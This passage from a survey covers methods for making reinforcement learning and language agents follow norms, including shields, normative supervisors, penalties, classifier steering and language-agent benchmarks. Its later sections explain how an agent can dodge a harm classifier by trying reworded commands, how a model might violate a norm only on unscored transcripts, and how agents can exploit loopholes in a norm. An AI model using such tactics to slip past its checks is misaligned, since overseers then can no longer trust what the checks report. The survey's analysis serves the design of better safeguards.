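However, the designer has to look ahead. A mask that forbids only the turn into the private road lets the car drive to B, where it may have no lawful move. The designer has to notice this and also forbid "east" at A. Varricchione and colleagues proved that masks can express the same restrictions as shields.

### The normative supervisor

The normative supervisor uses a logic designed for norms. Neufeld's version can represent exceptions, priorities between norms, and rules that one thing counts as another. In the merchant's pacifist case, for example, a merchant under attack must negotiate, and unloading its cargo counts as negotiating. In every state, the supervisor does the following:

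1. It turns the labels into facts and adds the assumption that the agent takes a particular action.
2. A theorem prover derives what is obligatory and what is true.
3. The supervisor counts every obligation that the prover can't show to be fulfilled as a violation.
4. After repeating this for each action, it permits the actions with no violations. If there are none, it permits those with the fewest.

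When bandits attack the merchant in a dangerous area, fighting breaks two norms and unloading breaks only one, so the merchant has to unload. The supervisor can therefore enforce a duty that arises from a violation, whereas an ordinary shield would have no permitted action left in this situation.

But counting treats all violations alike, so an action that breaks one serious norm is chosen over one that breaks two trivial ones. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) adds a ranking of the values behind the norms, such as safety above duty, but uses it only to choose between actions with equally few violations, so the problem remains when the counts differ.

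The supervisor also checks only the current step, so it would let the car drive to B and then have to choose between the private road, stopping and reversing. In the Pac-Man tests with the supervisor, every remaining violation happened when Pac-Man had no permitted move.

Neufeld and van Berkel ran a trained taxi agent with and without their program for 100 episodes each. In a hurricane, the taxi had to be in a safe place or at least heading for one. With a passenger aboard, it had to be at the destination or heading there, but the hurricane rule took priority.

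| | Without the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers delivered | 98% | 55% |
| Violations per episode: not in a safe place | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| Violations per episode: not heading for one | 6.97 | 0 |
| Violations per episode: not at the destination | 2.66 | 6.24 |
| Violations per episode: not heading there | 0.39 | 0 |

The program eliminated the violations that the taxi could avoid by choosing a different direction. The other violations remained because the taxi can't reach a shelter or a destination in one step. Deliveries fell partly because the taxi waited in safe places until the episode ran out of time. The rules require some of these failures, so 55% understates how well the taxi did its job.

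Running a theorem prover at every step is slow, so Neufeld computed the number of violations in advance for every combination of relevant labels and actions and stored the results in a table. This took about half a second for the merchant and cut the time for 500 training episodes from 733 to 3.3 milliseconds. However, the table doubles in size with every additional label. The supervisor's logic also can't express rules about order or timing.

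### Planning a small departure from the policy

Adam and Eiter's policy fixes look several steps ahead. A planner considers sequences of k actions and, for each sequence, every possible response from the environment. It picks the sequence whose worst-case penalty for violations is lowest. If several sequences tie, it picks the one closest to the agent's own ranking of actions. The agent carries out the first action, and the planner then plans again.

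With k = 1, this amounts to the normative supervisor. With k = 2, the planner can detect the trap at B while the car is still at A. A shield handles traps at any distance because the program computes the whole winning region in advance.

Adam and Eiter measured the effect of k in a game in which an agent crosses a 100 × 100 grid. The agent had learned to take the shortest route, and the new norm forbade stepping on plants and frogs. The frogs moved at random, so the planner had to allow for all their possible moves. It considered only what was within five cells of the agent.

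| Steps planned ahead | Plants only: killed | Time per step | Plants and frogs: killed | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11.2 | under 0.01 s | 6.8 | 0.05 s |
| 1 | 6.0 | 0.27 s | 3.0 | 0.42 s |
| 2 | 5.3 | 0.27 s | 2.6 | 0.51 s |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.28 s | 1.7 | 1.4 s |
| 6 | 2.7 | 0.41 s | 1.7 | 6.5 s |

Planning one step ahead prevented about half of the deaths in both worlds. In the world with frogs, planning six steps ahead took more than four times as long as planning four and prevented no more deaths. The agent killed some plants and frogs even with planning, partly because violations were weighed against reaching the target in these tests so that the agent wouldn't get stuck.

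OFTEN-DEEPRL builds policy fixes into training. Lopez-Miguel describes it as reinforcement learning from demonstrations, in which a neural network learns from examples of good behaviour. Neufeld and colleagues point out that both methods cover only rules that apply at every step, not duties with a deadline.

### Learning what to block

Some researchers have tried to learn the restrictions instead of computing them from a model. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020) describes "safe padding", which predicts unsafe actions during learning and keeps the agent from exploring them. A learner without any prior information about what is dangerous can't match a shield's guarantee, because it would have to predict a danger correctly before first encountering it.

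A more recent method learns from demonstrators who follow the rules. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to learning a shield. If all demonstrators take the same action in a state, the agent treats that action as obligatory. If they take different actions, it treats those actions as permitted and all others as forbidden. The agent then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to choose among the permitted actions. In a simulated supermarket, it learned faster than standard methods and broke no norms.

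The method assumes that every action has only one possible outcome. Under that assumption, the agent stays in states that the demonstrators visited, but a single unexpected outcome could take it to a state for which it has no examples. Even without unexpected outcomes, the agent can break rules that depend on past events. Suppose one demonstrator serves Ana a drink at the table and later passes her in the hall, while another passes her at the table and serves her in the hall. The agent learns that it is allowed to serve her in both places. Unless its state records the first drink, it can serve her twice and break the rule of one drink per guest.

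### Blocking compared with penalties

| | Blocking | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Safety during training | no violations if the shield's premises hold | the agent may break rules while it learns |
| Knowledge needed | a model for shields and policy fixes; only rules and labels for masks and the supervisor | rules, labels and the size of each penalty, or a budget |
| Cost per step | small for masks and precomputed shields, up to seconds for planning | small, one update per automaton |
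| Unavoidable violations | no shield exists; the supervisor and policy fixes choose the least bad action | the agent can learn to avoid the situation, or to accept the smallest total penalty |
| After the monitor is removed | depends on how the agent learned | the agent keeps its policy, but may still need the automaton's state |

In the car example, the methods treat a small risk differently. Suppose the route through B is worth 5 points more, and the barrier is down on one trip in a hundred. A shield blocks the route completely. An agent penalized for entering the private road takes the route unless the penalty exceeds 500 points. An agent allowed one violation per 200 trips can take the route on half of its trips.

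Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn violations of temporal rules into penalties and use a multiplier to limit them. They report consistently fewer violations in a driving simulator and another test environment, but don't guarantee that none will occur. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead restrict policy updates, accepting only policies that satisfy a rule with a stated probability. A rule that allowed a 1% chance of entering the private road would leave the route through B open. Their algorithm finds a policy that small changes can't improve, which may not be the best one overall.

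### After the monitor is removed

A shielded agent may not have learned the rule. Suppose the car earns 10 points for reaching the customer and γ = 0.9, so going south from A is worth 9. The value the car learns for going east depends on how the shield works.

| Shield during training | Learned value of east at A | Choice without the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Removes east before the choice | stays at its starting estimate | south if that estimate is below 9 |
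| Replaces east with south and credits east with the result | 9 | either |
| Replaces east with south and punishes the choice of east | below 9 | south |

If the car goes east after the designer removes the shield, it reaches B without having practised there. It may enter the private road even when the barrier is up. Alshiekh and colleagues say that a shield that replaces actions must stay on after training. They say that even punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid unsafe actions. They didn't test their agents without the shield, so their experiments don't show how often the agents would break the rules.

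In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld proposed that the supervisor let the agent act freely during training and penalize violations instead of blocking them. The agent learns compliance as a separate objective that takes priority over its task. Every violation carries the same penalty, so doubling it doubles every policy's total penalty without changing which policy is most compliant.

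In the 2024 study, a merchant trained in this way acted without the supervisor. It went around the second dangerous area but fought the bandits in the first, because fighting and unloading had brought the same penalty. The merchant unloaded its cargo as required after Neufeld let it store the number of violations for each action and use it to break ties. On another map, it entered a dangerous area that it could have avoided, because the way around led through two others. A supervisor that looked only at the current step would have blocked this choice and caused more violations later.

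A designer can also combine the two methods, using penalties during training and blocking afterwards. Neufeld reports that in earlier tests, agents trained this way faced fewer situations where a violation was unavoidable and performed their task much better than agents with blocking alone.

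## Social rules in text games and repeated games

In most of the tests so far, a game or simulator supplied the labels. The Pac-Man program records whether Pac-Man has eaten a ghost, and even the cocktail-party robot's monitor needed only a guest's age. Rules about how to treat other people are harder to check, because a game usually has no variable for whether a remark was cruel. The labels have to come from people who annotate the scenes, or from a classifier, a model trained on such annotations to label new ones.

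### Harm marked in the source code

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) released Jiminy Cricket, an annotated set of 25 text adventures from the 1980s company Infocom. The player reads a scene description, types a command such as "take key", and earns points for solving puzzles. Annotators spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code to mark morally relevant events. They labeled each event as good or bad, noted whether it affects the player or others, and rated its seriousness from 1 to 3. Murder counts as 3, theft as 2 and attempted theft as 1. An act marked as bad could still be justified on balance.

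The games often award points for harm or leave it unpenalized. One game gives the player points for killing a lizard gruesomely, while another gives nothing for helping an old man. For each game, human experts wrote a route that earns the full score with few unnecessary immoral acts. On these routes, 17.2% of the rewarded actions are still immoral, and the harm to others, weighted by seriousness, totals 14.12 per run. A player apparently has to do some harm to earn every point, so the task and the rule conflict more than they did in Breakout.

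### A penalty in the reward or at the moment of choice

Hendrycks and colleagues started with an agent in which GPT-2, an early language model, proposes commands and a network trained by Q-learning picks one. They added a classifier that takes each command as a sentence, such as "I take the key." Its input doesn't include the scene, so its output can't depend on whose key it is.

They compared two uses of its verdict. The first subtracts 0.5 from the reward after an immoral action. The second acts before the choice and lowers the estimated value of every command that the classifier rejects:

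Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10 if the classifier's score for a is above a threshold, and Q(s, a) otherwise.

A deduction of 10 amounts to a ban in most cases. It works much like a formal shield, except that it does not look ahead and relies on a label that can be wrong. The researchers also tested both methods with the annotators' labels instead of the classifier.

| Method | Labels from | Harm per run | Remaining points earned, % |
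|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Penalty in the reward | classifier | 2.15 | 3.68 |
| Lower action value | classifier | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| Penalty in the reward | annotators | 1.26 | 3.64 |
| Lower action value | annotators | 0.13 | 3.52 |

With correct labels, lowering the value resulted in about a tenth as much harm as using the reward penalty, but the difference was small with the classifier.

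The two deductions differ in both size and timing, so the comparison is hard to interpret. If a harmful act earns 5 points, the reward penalty leaves 4.5, while lowering the value leaves −5. A larger reward penalty might have closed part of the gap. An agent also has to commit a harmful act before it can learn from a penalty. Lowering the value reduced harm at every stage of training. However, a penalty can be based on the action's outcome, which isn't available to the classifier beforehand.

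The drop from 3.13 to 1.90 is 39%. Hendrycks and colleagues report 64%, apparently because they divided by the lower number. More than half of the drop comes from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, and harm increased in three others. The agents earned less than 4% of the remaining points, although their runs started at five different places along the experts' routes. The small loss of points is therefore weak evidence that a more capable agent could avoid harm with a similarly small loss.

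### Mixing a classifier into a finished agent

In 2023, Pan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI, a larger benchmark of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. The player picks each action from a list. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains that every choice leads to one fixed next scene, so researchers can judge the choice by that scene's labels. The labels cover thirteen kinds of violation, including deception, stealing and killing, as well as gains in power and losses in other characters' well-being.

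Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used ten of the benchmark's 30 test games. They trained an agent for points in each game, then changed how it chose actions without retraining it. They call this test-time policy shaping. A classifier gives each available action a a score C(a) for an attribute such as deception. The softmax function turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1, with higher scores getting higher probabilities. To avoid the attribute, the method reverses the sign of the scores:

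P_classifier(a) = softmax(−C(a)) and P_agent(a) = softmax(Q(s, a)).

The new policy is a weighted average of the two:

π(a) = (1 − α) P_agent(a) + α P_classifier(a).

The parameter α sets how much the classifier controls the agent's decisions, from not at all at α = 0 to entirely at α = 1. For several attributes, the method averages the classifiers' probabilities.

If the agent would lie with probability 0.8 and the classifier gives lying a probability of 0.1, mixing the two with α = 0.5 makes the agent lie with probability 0.45. At this α, a lie always keeps at least half of its original probability, so mixing discourages violations without blocking them.

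In the table, points are a percentage of those available, and violations are relative to an agent that acts at random.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 142 |
| Mixed, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 79 |
| Classifier alone, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 65 |
| Trained under a penalty | 27.7 | 106 | 98 |
| Avoids violations using the true labels | 13.1 | 82 | 34 |

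Each mixed or true-label agent avoided only one attribute. Their deception scores come from the agents that avoided deception, while their points and total violations are averages over agents that avoided different attributes.

At α = 0.5, violations fell by 38% and points by 47%. The lost points amounted to about four fifths of what the agent had gained over random play through training. The agent trained with a penalty, in which a classifier lowered the values of its actions during training, kept 93% of the points and committed only slightly more violations. For violations as a whole, the penalty therefore offers the better trade-off, although Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their mixing method outperforms it. Mixing is more useful when retraining is impractical or the designer cares about one kind of violation.

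Mixing moved both points and total violations towards the random agent's scores, so some of the improvement may come from weakening the pursuit of points. Reversing the direction of steering shows that the classifiers also influence the agent's behaviour. With α = 0.8, deception was 71 when the classifier steered the agent away from it and 159 when it steered the agent towards it. For killing, the figures were 74 and 144.

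Unfairness was the exception, scoring 103 when the agent was supposed to avoid it and 102 when it was supposed to seek it. The unfairness classifier was right 67% of the time overall, but unfair choices were so rare that, judging by its reported scores, only about one in 75 of the choices it flagged was unfair. For deception, about three in ten flags were correct.

Steering an agent away from one kind of violation can also lead it to commit another. In many scenes the alternative to killing someone is to deceive them, so agents that killed less tended to deceive more.

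### Not defecting against a cooperator

A program can check some social rules without a classifier. In a repeated game, two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect, and the program can check a rule from the record of their moves. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. The norm is not to defect against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, so a monitor needs to store only the partner's last move.

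Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used PPO to train Gemma2-2b, a small language model, with a penalty of 3 points for breaking this norm. In the example above, an agent whose partner always cooperates earns 4 points a round by always defecting and 3 by cooperating. The penalty lowers the 4 points to 1 from the second round on, so cooperating earns more.

Against a partner who starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's previous move, the norm leaves a loophole:

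| Agent's moves | Partner's moves | Violations | Agent's average points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| always cooperate | always cooperate | 0 | 3 |
| defect, cooperate, defect, cooperate … | cooperate, defect, cooperate, defect … | 0 | 2 |
| always defect | cooperate once, then defect | 1 | approaches 1 |

The alternating agent exploits its partner in every other round, but it never breaks the norm because it defects only after its partner has defected. Training only on the penalty doesn't favor steady cooperation over this pattern, but adding the game's points to the reward would.

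Tennant and colleagues found that moral rewards could make a model unlearn selfish play, and that the new behaviour carried over to four other games of this type. But this behaviour broke down when they swapped the words for the two moves, so the model may have partly learned to produce a certain word rather than to cooperate. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar to prove that the model learned a general rule.

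A selfish partner can also exploit an agent that follows such a norm, as *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports from earlier studies. For example, the partner can cooperate in one round and defect in the next, when the norm requires the agent to cooperate.

### Language agents with written and unwritten rules

Newer tests give language agents longer tasks with more rules. In τ-bench (2024), an agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop under a written policy, and can look up and change records. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that in the later version, τ²-bench, an agent has to refuse some requests and carry out others correctly. The benchmark checks the final database and some of what the agent said.

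An agent that gets a reward only at the end of such a conversation can't easily learn which step went wrong. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) adds a reward for each turn and adjusts these rewards by analysing recorded runs. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train one model to write instructions for another. In a simplified version of τ-bench without a simulated customer, this raised the success rate by about 17 percentage points to 91% on shop tasks, and by 18 points to 83% on airline tasks. The learned instructions emphasised strict step-by-step procedures.

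An overall success rate counts rule-breaking and other mistakes together. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) reports them separately in a test where a second language model reviews the agent's actions, like a monitor. With the reviewer, average success on τ²-bench rose from 48.7% to 55.8%, and the share of failures due to policy violations fell from 31% to 18%. If these shares refer to the same runs, violations caused about 16% of all tasks to fail without the reviewer and 8% with it. But the reviewer also flagged correct actions as wrong, and the share of failures from saying too much rose from 10% to 27%.

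An agent may also have to work out an unwritten rule. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places agents in simulated cafés, shops and similar settings with 50 arbitrary norms, such as using a particular door or queueing in a zigzag. A red cross appears over anyone who breaks the norm. The agent has 200 steps to infer the norm, then must complete new tasks without violating it.

| Agent | Task completed without a violation, % |
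|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 |
| DQN, using a description of the state | 8.0 |
| DQN, using images | 12.7 |

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm more than doubled its success, so its main difficulty was inferring the norm. The language models learned mostly from their own violations and hardly at all from watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a false belief about the norm even though other agents acted against that belief 173 times without being punished.

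The DQN agents trained for a million steps on each norm, with a penalty for every violation and collision. The agent that used a description of the state always completed its task without these penalties, but its average task completion was 10.7% with them. Most of the DQN agents' few successes were on norms about which places an agent may enter. None were on norms about procedure, some of which depend on what the agent has done before.

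Li and colleagues also trained a small language model by reinforcement learning on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17. Rewarding it for permitted actions raised its success rate from 0 to 2%. Training it to judge other agents' actions as well raised the rate to 13.7% (7 of 51 test runs). The model got better at its training exercises, but little of that improvement carried over to unfamiliar norms.

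### Satisfying the classifier instead of the rule

When a classifier decides what counts as a violation, an agent can score well by committing harmful acts that the classifier misses. Suppose it misses 5% of thefts, and there are 20 ways to word a command for the same theft. If the errors are independent, an agent that picks a wording at random escapes the penalty 5% of the time. An agent that tries all 20 and keeps one that brings no penalty succeeds if the classifier misses at least one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Exploiting the classifier's errors differs from what Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, in which the agent exploits an exception in the norm itself.

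In Jiminy Cricket, harm fell to 1.90 with the classifier and to 0.13 with the annotators' labels, so classifier errors matter. The results don't show whether the agents learned to seek out those errors. Researchers could test this by tracking the classifier's count of violations and the annotators' count during training. If only the classifier's count fell, the agent would be learning to satisfy the classifier.

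A test that scores answers with the classifier used in training can't detect this. In *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024), the reward was a classifier's probability that an answer was good. For the value "authority", this probability rose from 91.58% to 98.83% on new questions. The increase could reflect better answers, answers that exploit the classifier, or both.

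In both Jiminy Cricket and MACHIAVELLI, agents trained against a classifier did less harm according to the separate annotations, which is evidence that this training can also reduce real violations. But these agents were weak by current standards and had limited training, so they may not have found many of the harmful actions that the classifier misses. In test-time policy shaping, the agent never trains against the classifier and so can't learn to exploit it, but the classifier's ordinary errors still affect the agent's choices.

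Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, warn that learned reward models can give credit for superficial features such as tone or length. They propose learning constraints from good and bad examples, then using the constraints as costs in a constrained optimization problem. In a small text-navigation test, this method led to fewer violations after the danger zones moved. However, a learned constraint can also have blind spots that an agent could exploit.

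Classifier errors can also stop a violation budget from working. If the classifier misses harm, the penalty ends up too low, as with the underestimated costs in the robot tasks. False alarms make the penalty too high. For example, if the limit is 5% harmful answers and the classifier reports 10% when the true rate is 4%, the multiplier keeps rising.

*Safety as a Budget* (2026) identifies this problem and another in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm for language models. GRPO scores each of several answers to the same prompt by taking its reward, subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four answers are equally helpful but one of them is harmful, their rewards might be 0, 0, 0 and −λ. GRPO converts these to 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73 whatever the size of λ, so raising this multiplier has no effect.

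The proposed method corrects the classifier's scores using a few hundred labelled answers and applies the multiplier in a way that preserves its effect. On new prompts, 4.8% of answers were harmful, compared with 8.9% under standard GRPO. Harm also fell on a benchmark not used in training, which suggests the model learned more than how to satisfy the classifier. The comparison doesn't show how much each of the two changes contributed.

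*Norms at a Price* (2026) argues more broadly that, even with a perfect classifier, training scores a finite record of what the model did, while a norm covers a type of conduct wherever it occurs. If transcripts are scored only on weekdays, a model that never reveals private data gets the same reward as one that reveals it only at weekends, so the reward doesn't favor the first. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) adds that a reward can teach a norm only as a penalty for violating it, which a large enough gain can outweigh, and that this also holds for Lagrange multipliers.

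The argument doesn't show that training will produce the weekend model, which has to learn an additional distinction. Scoring transcripts at random would make that distinction useless if the model couldn't predict which ones would be scored. But random scoring wouldn't catch violations that the classifier can't detect.

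## Why results differ between domains

A penalty for eating ghosts reduced violations in Pac-Man by 99.8%, while an agent trained under a penalty in the text games of MACHIAVELLI committed only 35% fewer violations. This gap is weak evidence about the penalties because the two tests differ in almost everything else.

| Domain | Type of rule | Source of labels | Size of the state | Measure reported | Baseline | Result |
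|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocktail party | one drink and one snack each, no alcohol for minors | simulator | map, guests and items, plus about 17 automaton states | correct deliveries | none | 4 out of 4 |
| Minecraft-style grid | steps in a fixed order | simulator | position and heading, plus automaton states | tasks learned | none | 10 out of 10 |
| Pac-Man | never eat a ghost | game program | 83 features or an image, plus automaton states | ghosts per game, game score | same learner without the rule | from 3.7 ghosts to 0.009 |
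| Doom (Remedy Rush) | limit on poison items | game engine | image of 160 × 120 pixels | cost and reward per run | PPO, which ignores the cost | from 52 poison items to 5 |
| Simulated car | limit on contact with hazards | simulator | sensor readings, plus the unspent budget | cost per run, task score | CPO, which also limits the cost | from 16.75 to 0.22 |
| Jiminy Cricket | avoid harmful acts | classifier or annotators | text of the scene | harm per run, share of points | same agent without the rule | from 3.13 to 1.90 with the classifier |
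| MACHIAVELLI | avoid thirteen kinds of violation | classifier | text of the scene | violations relative to a random agent | agent trained for points | from 162 to 106 |

The raw results have different units. The party score counts deliveries, not violations, and 4 is perfect. In Doom, a cost of 5 means five poison items in a run of 2,100 steps. Pac-Man can eat at most four ghosts in a whole game. In MACHIAVELLI, a figure of 106 means the agent committed 6% more violations than one that acts at random.

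Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, searched seven databases for research on ethical behaviour in reinforcement learning agents. They kept 62 of 605 results according to their introduction, or 48 according to their description of the selection. Very few test environments were shared between teams. Several teams had studied the fair sharing of resources, but only two papers used Pac-Man with a ban on eating ghosts, and the four papers about rubbish blocking an agent's path all came from one team. Researchers generally compared their agents with agents that had no ethical component, which can show that a method works but not that it works better than another method.

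Shared benchmarks such as HASARD and CRAX now make it easier to compare methods that limit costs. But in each of HASARD's six tasks, the agent incurs a cost for an immediate event, such as taking poison or standing on lava. None of the tasks tests whether the agent meets a deadline or fulfills a duty that arises from a violation.

### Violations removed and score kept

Two ratios make the results easier to compare:

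violations removed = 1 − v / v₀

score kept = s / s₀

Here v and s are the violations and task score of the agent under the rule, and v₀ and s₀ are the same measures for an agent that ignores the rule. The figures below use results from Neufeld and colleagues for Pac-Man and from Tomilin and colleagues for Doom.

| Test | Method | Violations removed, % | Score kept, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man: eat no ghosts | DQN with a penalty | 99.8 | 58 |
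| Pac-Man: eat only blue ghosts | DQN with a penalty | 97 | 81 |
| Pac-Man: eat a ghost before 100 points | DQN with a penalty | 81 | 97 |
| Doom: carry weapons, easiest level | PPOPID | 54 | 93 |
| Doom: carry weapons, hardest level | PPOPID | 71 | 140 |
| Doom: avoid poison, easiest level | PPOPID | 91 | 75 |
| Doom: avoid poison, hardest level | PPOPID | 92 | 25 |
| Doom: spare bystanders, easiest level | PPOPID | 88 | 55 |
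| Doom: spare bystanders, hardest level | PPOPID | 94 | 42 |
| Jiminy Cricket, classifier | lower action value | 39 | 99 |
| Jiminy Cricket, annotators' labels | lower action value | 96 | 96 |
| MACHIAVELLI | penalty in training | 35 | 93 |
| MACHIAVELLI | mixing, α = 0.5 | 38 | 53 |

The six Doom results come from one method with the same amount of training, yet the share of the score it kept ranges from 25% to 140%. Much of the variation in the table therefore comes from the tasks. The 140% is possible because an overloaded agent moves more slowly, so staying within the weight limit helps it deliver weapons.

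The share of its score that an agent keeps under a rule can overstate or understate the rule's effect on performance. The Pac-Man agent that followed the rule kept only 58% of the baseline's score, but about 740 of the baseline's 1,490 points came from eating ghosts. It scored about 16% more than the baseline did without those points. In MACHIAVELLI, the share kept understates the loss, because even a random agent earns 12% of the points. Of the points that training added above that level, the mixed agent kept only 20% and the agent trained under a penalty kept 89%.

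The share of violations removed also depends on the cost limit the designer sets. PPOPID's cost settled at about 50 in the easiest weapons task and about 5 in the poison task, and training did not reward the agent for reducing it much further.

Neither ratio is available for the cocktail party or the Minecraft-style grid because De Giacomo and colleagues didn't report violations or train an agent without the bolt. The merchant's test results are single routes. For the simulated car, the ratios would be 99% and 97%, but they aren't comparable with the others because CPO is itself designed to limit the cost. In their robot tests, Wagner and colleagues compared constrained methods with one another and reported the share of runs without a violation, not the number of violations removed.

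### The delay before a penalty

Pac-Man gets the penalty for eating a ghost immediately, but the penalty for failing to eat one comes only when the score reaches 100 points. DQN removed 99.8% of violations of the ban on eating ghosts and 81% of violations of the deadline for eating one. The figures were almost the same when it learned from images. However, the rules also differ in difficulty, since catching a ghost takes more skill than avoiding one.

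The DeepDFA experiments better separate the effect of delayed reward from that of task difficulty, because they tested the same tasks with two reward schedules. On tasks with forbidden items, agents with correct labels achieved the full return when they received a reward signal for each step of progress, but about zero when the reward for success came only at the end.

An automaton can help an agent learn from a delayed penalty if its state changes at the moment of the violation. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024), an agent had to drive to a package and back past a traffic light, and the penalty for running a red light came only when it got home. Agents given the correct automaton state learned the task, while agents with only a general-purpose memory made little progress. The correct state records the violation at the light, so the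 agent can learn that this state leads to a penalty. The Pac-Man deadline automaton can't help this way because its state doesn't change until the deadline.

### Violations that no policy can avoid

Chance can put an agent in a position where every action breaks a rule. In Neufeld and van Berkel's taxi test, a hurricane could start while the taxi was far from shelter. Their program removed all violations of the duty to head for a safe place, but only 20% of violations of the duty to be in one.

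If even the best policy commits u violations on average, a fairer measure is

(v₀ − v) / (v₀ − u).

Suppose a merchant who ignores the rules crosses two dangerous areas, only one of which is avoidable. A merchant who avoids that area removes 50% of all violations, but 100% of the avoidable ones. The second percentage is hard to calculate because the number of unavoidable violations, u, is usually unknown.

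In Pac-Man, agents that learned from images ate 0.0009 ghosts per game, so unavoidable violations can happen at most about once per 1,100 games in that maze. The supervisor's agents were often trapped between two ghosts, but an agent that learns from penalties can avoid such traps. In HASARD, Tomilin and colleagues designed every task so that the agent can always avoid costs. Human players still took four to six poison items per run, so the violations that remain may be avoidable.

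Following rules can also take more computation when events are random. In Adam and Eiter's grid, adding randomly moving frogs made planning six steps ahead about 16 times slower, though it still prevented about the same share of deaths.

### More rules and more automaton states

Each added automaton multiplies the size of a table of Q-values, but a neural network doesn't have to store every combination of states. Neufeld and colleagues give their network one input per automaton state. Ten automata with three states each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations but add only 30 inputs. The network still has to learn which combinations matter, and the Pac-Man tests used at most three norms.

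More rules also make it harder to choose penalties. In Ubisoft's tests, none of the fixed penalties worked when there were three requirements, but an agent with multipliers that adjusted during training learned its task while staying within five limits. The main obstacle here was finding the right penalty weights rather than representing the rules.

Long sequences are especially hard when labels are unreliable. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, asked agents to visit a growing number of places in order, with detections that were correct 80% of the time. The agents did well with up to three places, worse with four and very badly with five. If each required visit has an 80% chance of being detected correctly, the chance of an error-free sequence falls from 51% for three places to 33% for five. The agents' performance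 fell more sharply than that chance did, perhaps because they also had to infer the automaton from these sequences.

### When the labels are wrong

Nearly all the formal methods assume correct labels, and Jiminy Cricket gives the clearest evidence of how much this matters. With the same games, agent and method, replacing the classifier's labels with the annotators' labels raised the share of harm removed from 39% to 96%.

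When violations are rare, most penalties can be undeserved even if the detector is accurate. Suppose an agent violates a rule on one step in 1,000, and the detector catches every violation but also flags 1% of lawful steps. Over 100,000 steps, it flags all 100 violations and 999 lawful steps, so about 91% of penalties are undeserved. If training reduces violations to one step in 10,000, the undeserved share rises to 99%.

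The agent may still learn the rule. If the penalty is r, the detector misses a share m of violations and it flags a share f of lawful steps, then a violation costs (1 − m)r on average and a lawful step costs fr. The difference is

(1 − m − f)r.

In the example this difference is 0.99r, so the penalty deters the agent almost as well as it would with a perfect detector. If the detector also missed 20% of violations, the difference would be 0.79r. The merchant who needs a penalty above 103.1 to stop cutting wood would then need one above about 130.5.

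Neufeld and colleagues warn that undeserved penalties (false alarms) and missed penalties can slow learning and lead to worse policies. False alarms also lower the average reward of every step. With Pac-Man's penalty of 1,637 points per ghost, a false-alarm rate of 1% would subtract about 16 points per step on average, while a food pellet adds only 10. Over 100 steps, the agent would lose more than the 1,000 points that separate a win from a loss, so it might score higher by getting caught early.

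Errors that affect particular actions can change behaviour more directly. If a detector often mistakes blue ghosts for orange ones, Pac-Man may stop eating blue ghosts, even though it is allowed to eat them.

An automaton can also make a brief error permanent if its *broken* state has no exit. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, the chance of wrongly entering that state within 100 lawful steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The normative restraining bolt resets the automaton after each violation, which limits the damage to one undeserved penalty per false alarm.

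### Tracking a rule with uncertain labels

Li and colleagues tested three ways for an agent to estimate the automaton's state. The agent can accept the most likely label at each step, update a probability for each automaton state after each step, or use a network that estimates the state from the whole history.

Updating the probabilities step by step can go badly wrong when errors repeat. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to dig up gold and believes that a certain cell contains gold with probability 0.3. After it digs there once, the probability that the robot has gold is 0.3. After a second dig, the update raises this to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and after five digs to 0.83. But the cell either contains gold or doesn't, so digging again provides no new evidence.

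In the experiments, an agent that updated probabilities step by step often stayed in the entrance hall instead of cleaning the kitchen, because its estimated probability that the chores were done kept rising. In the traffic-light task, an agent that accepted the most likely label often reversed through the red light. Its camera faced forwards, so it couldn't see the light while reversing, and its estimate of the automaton's state didn't account for the possible violation.

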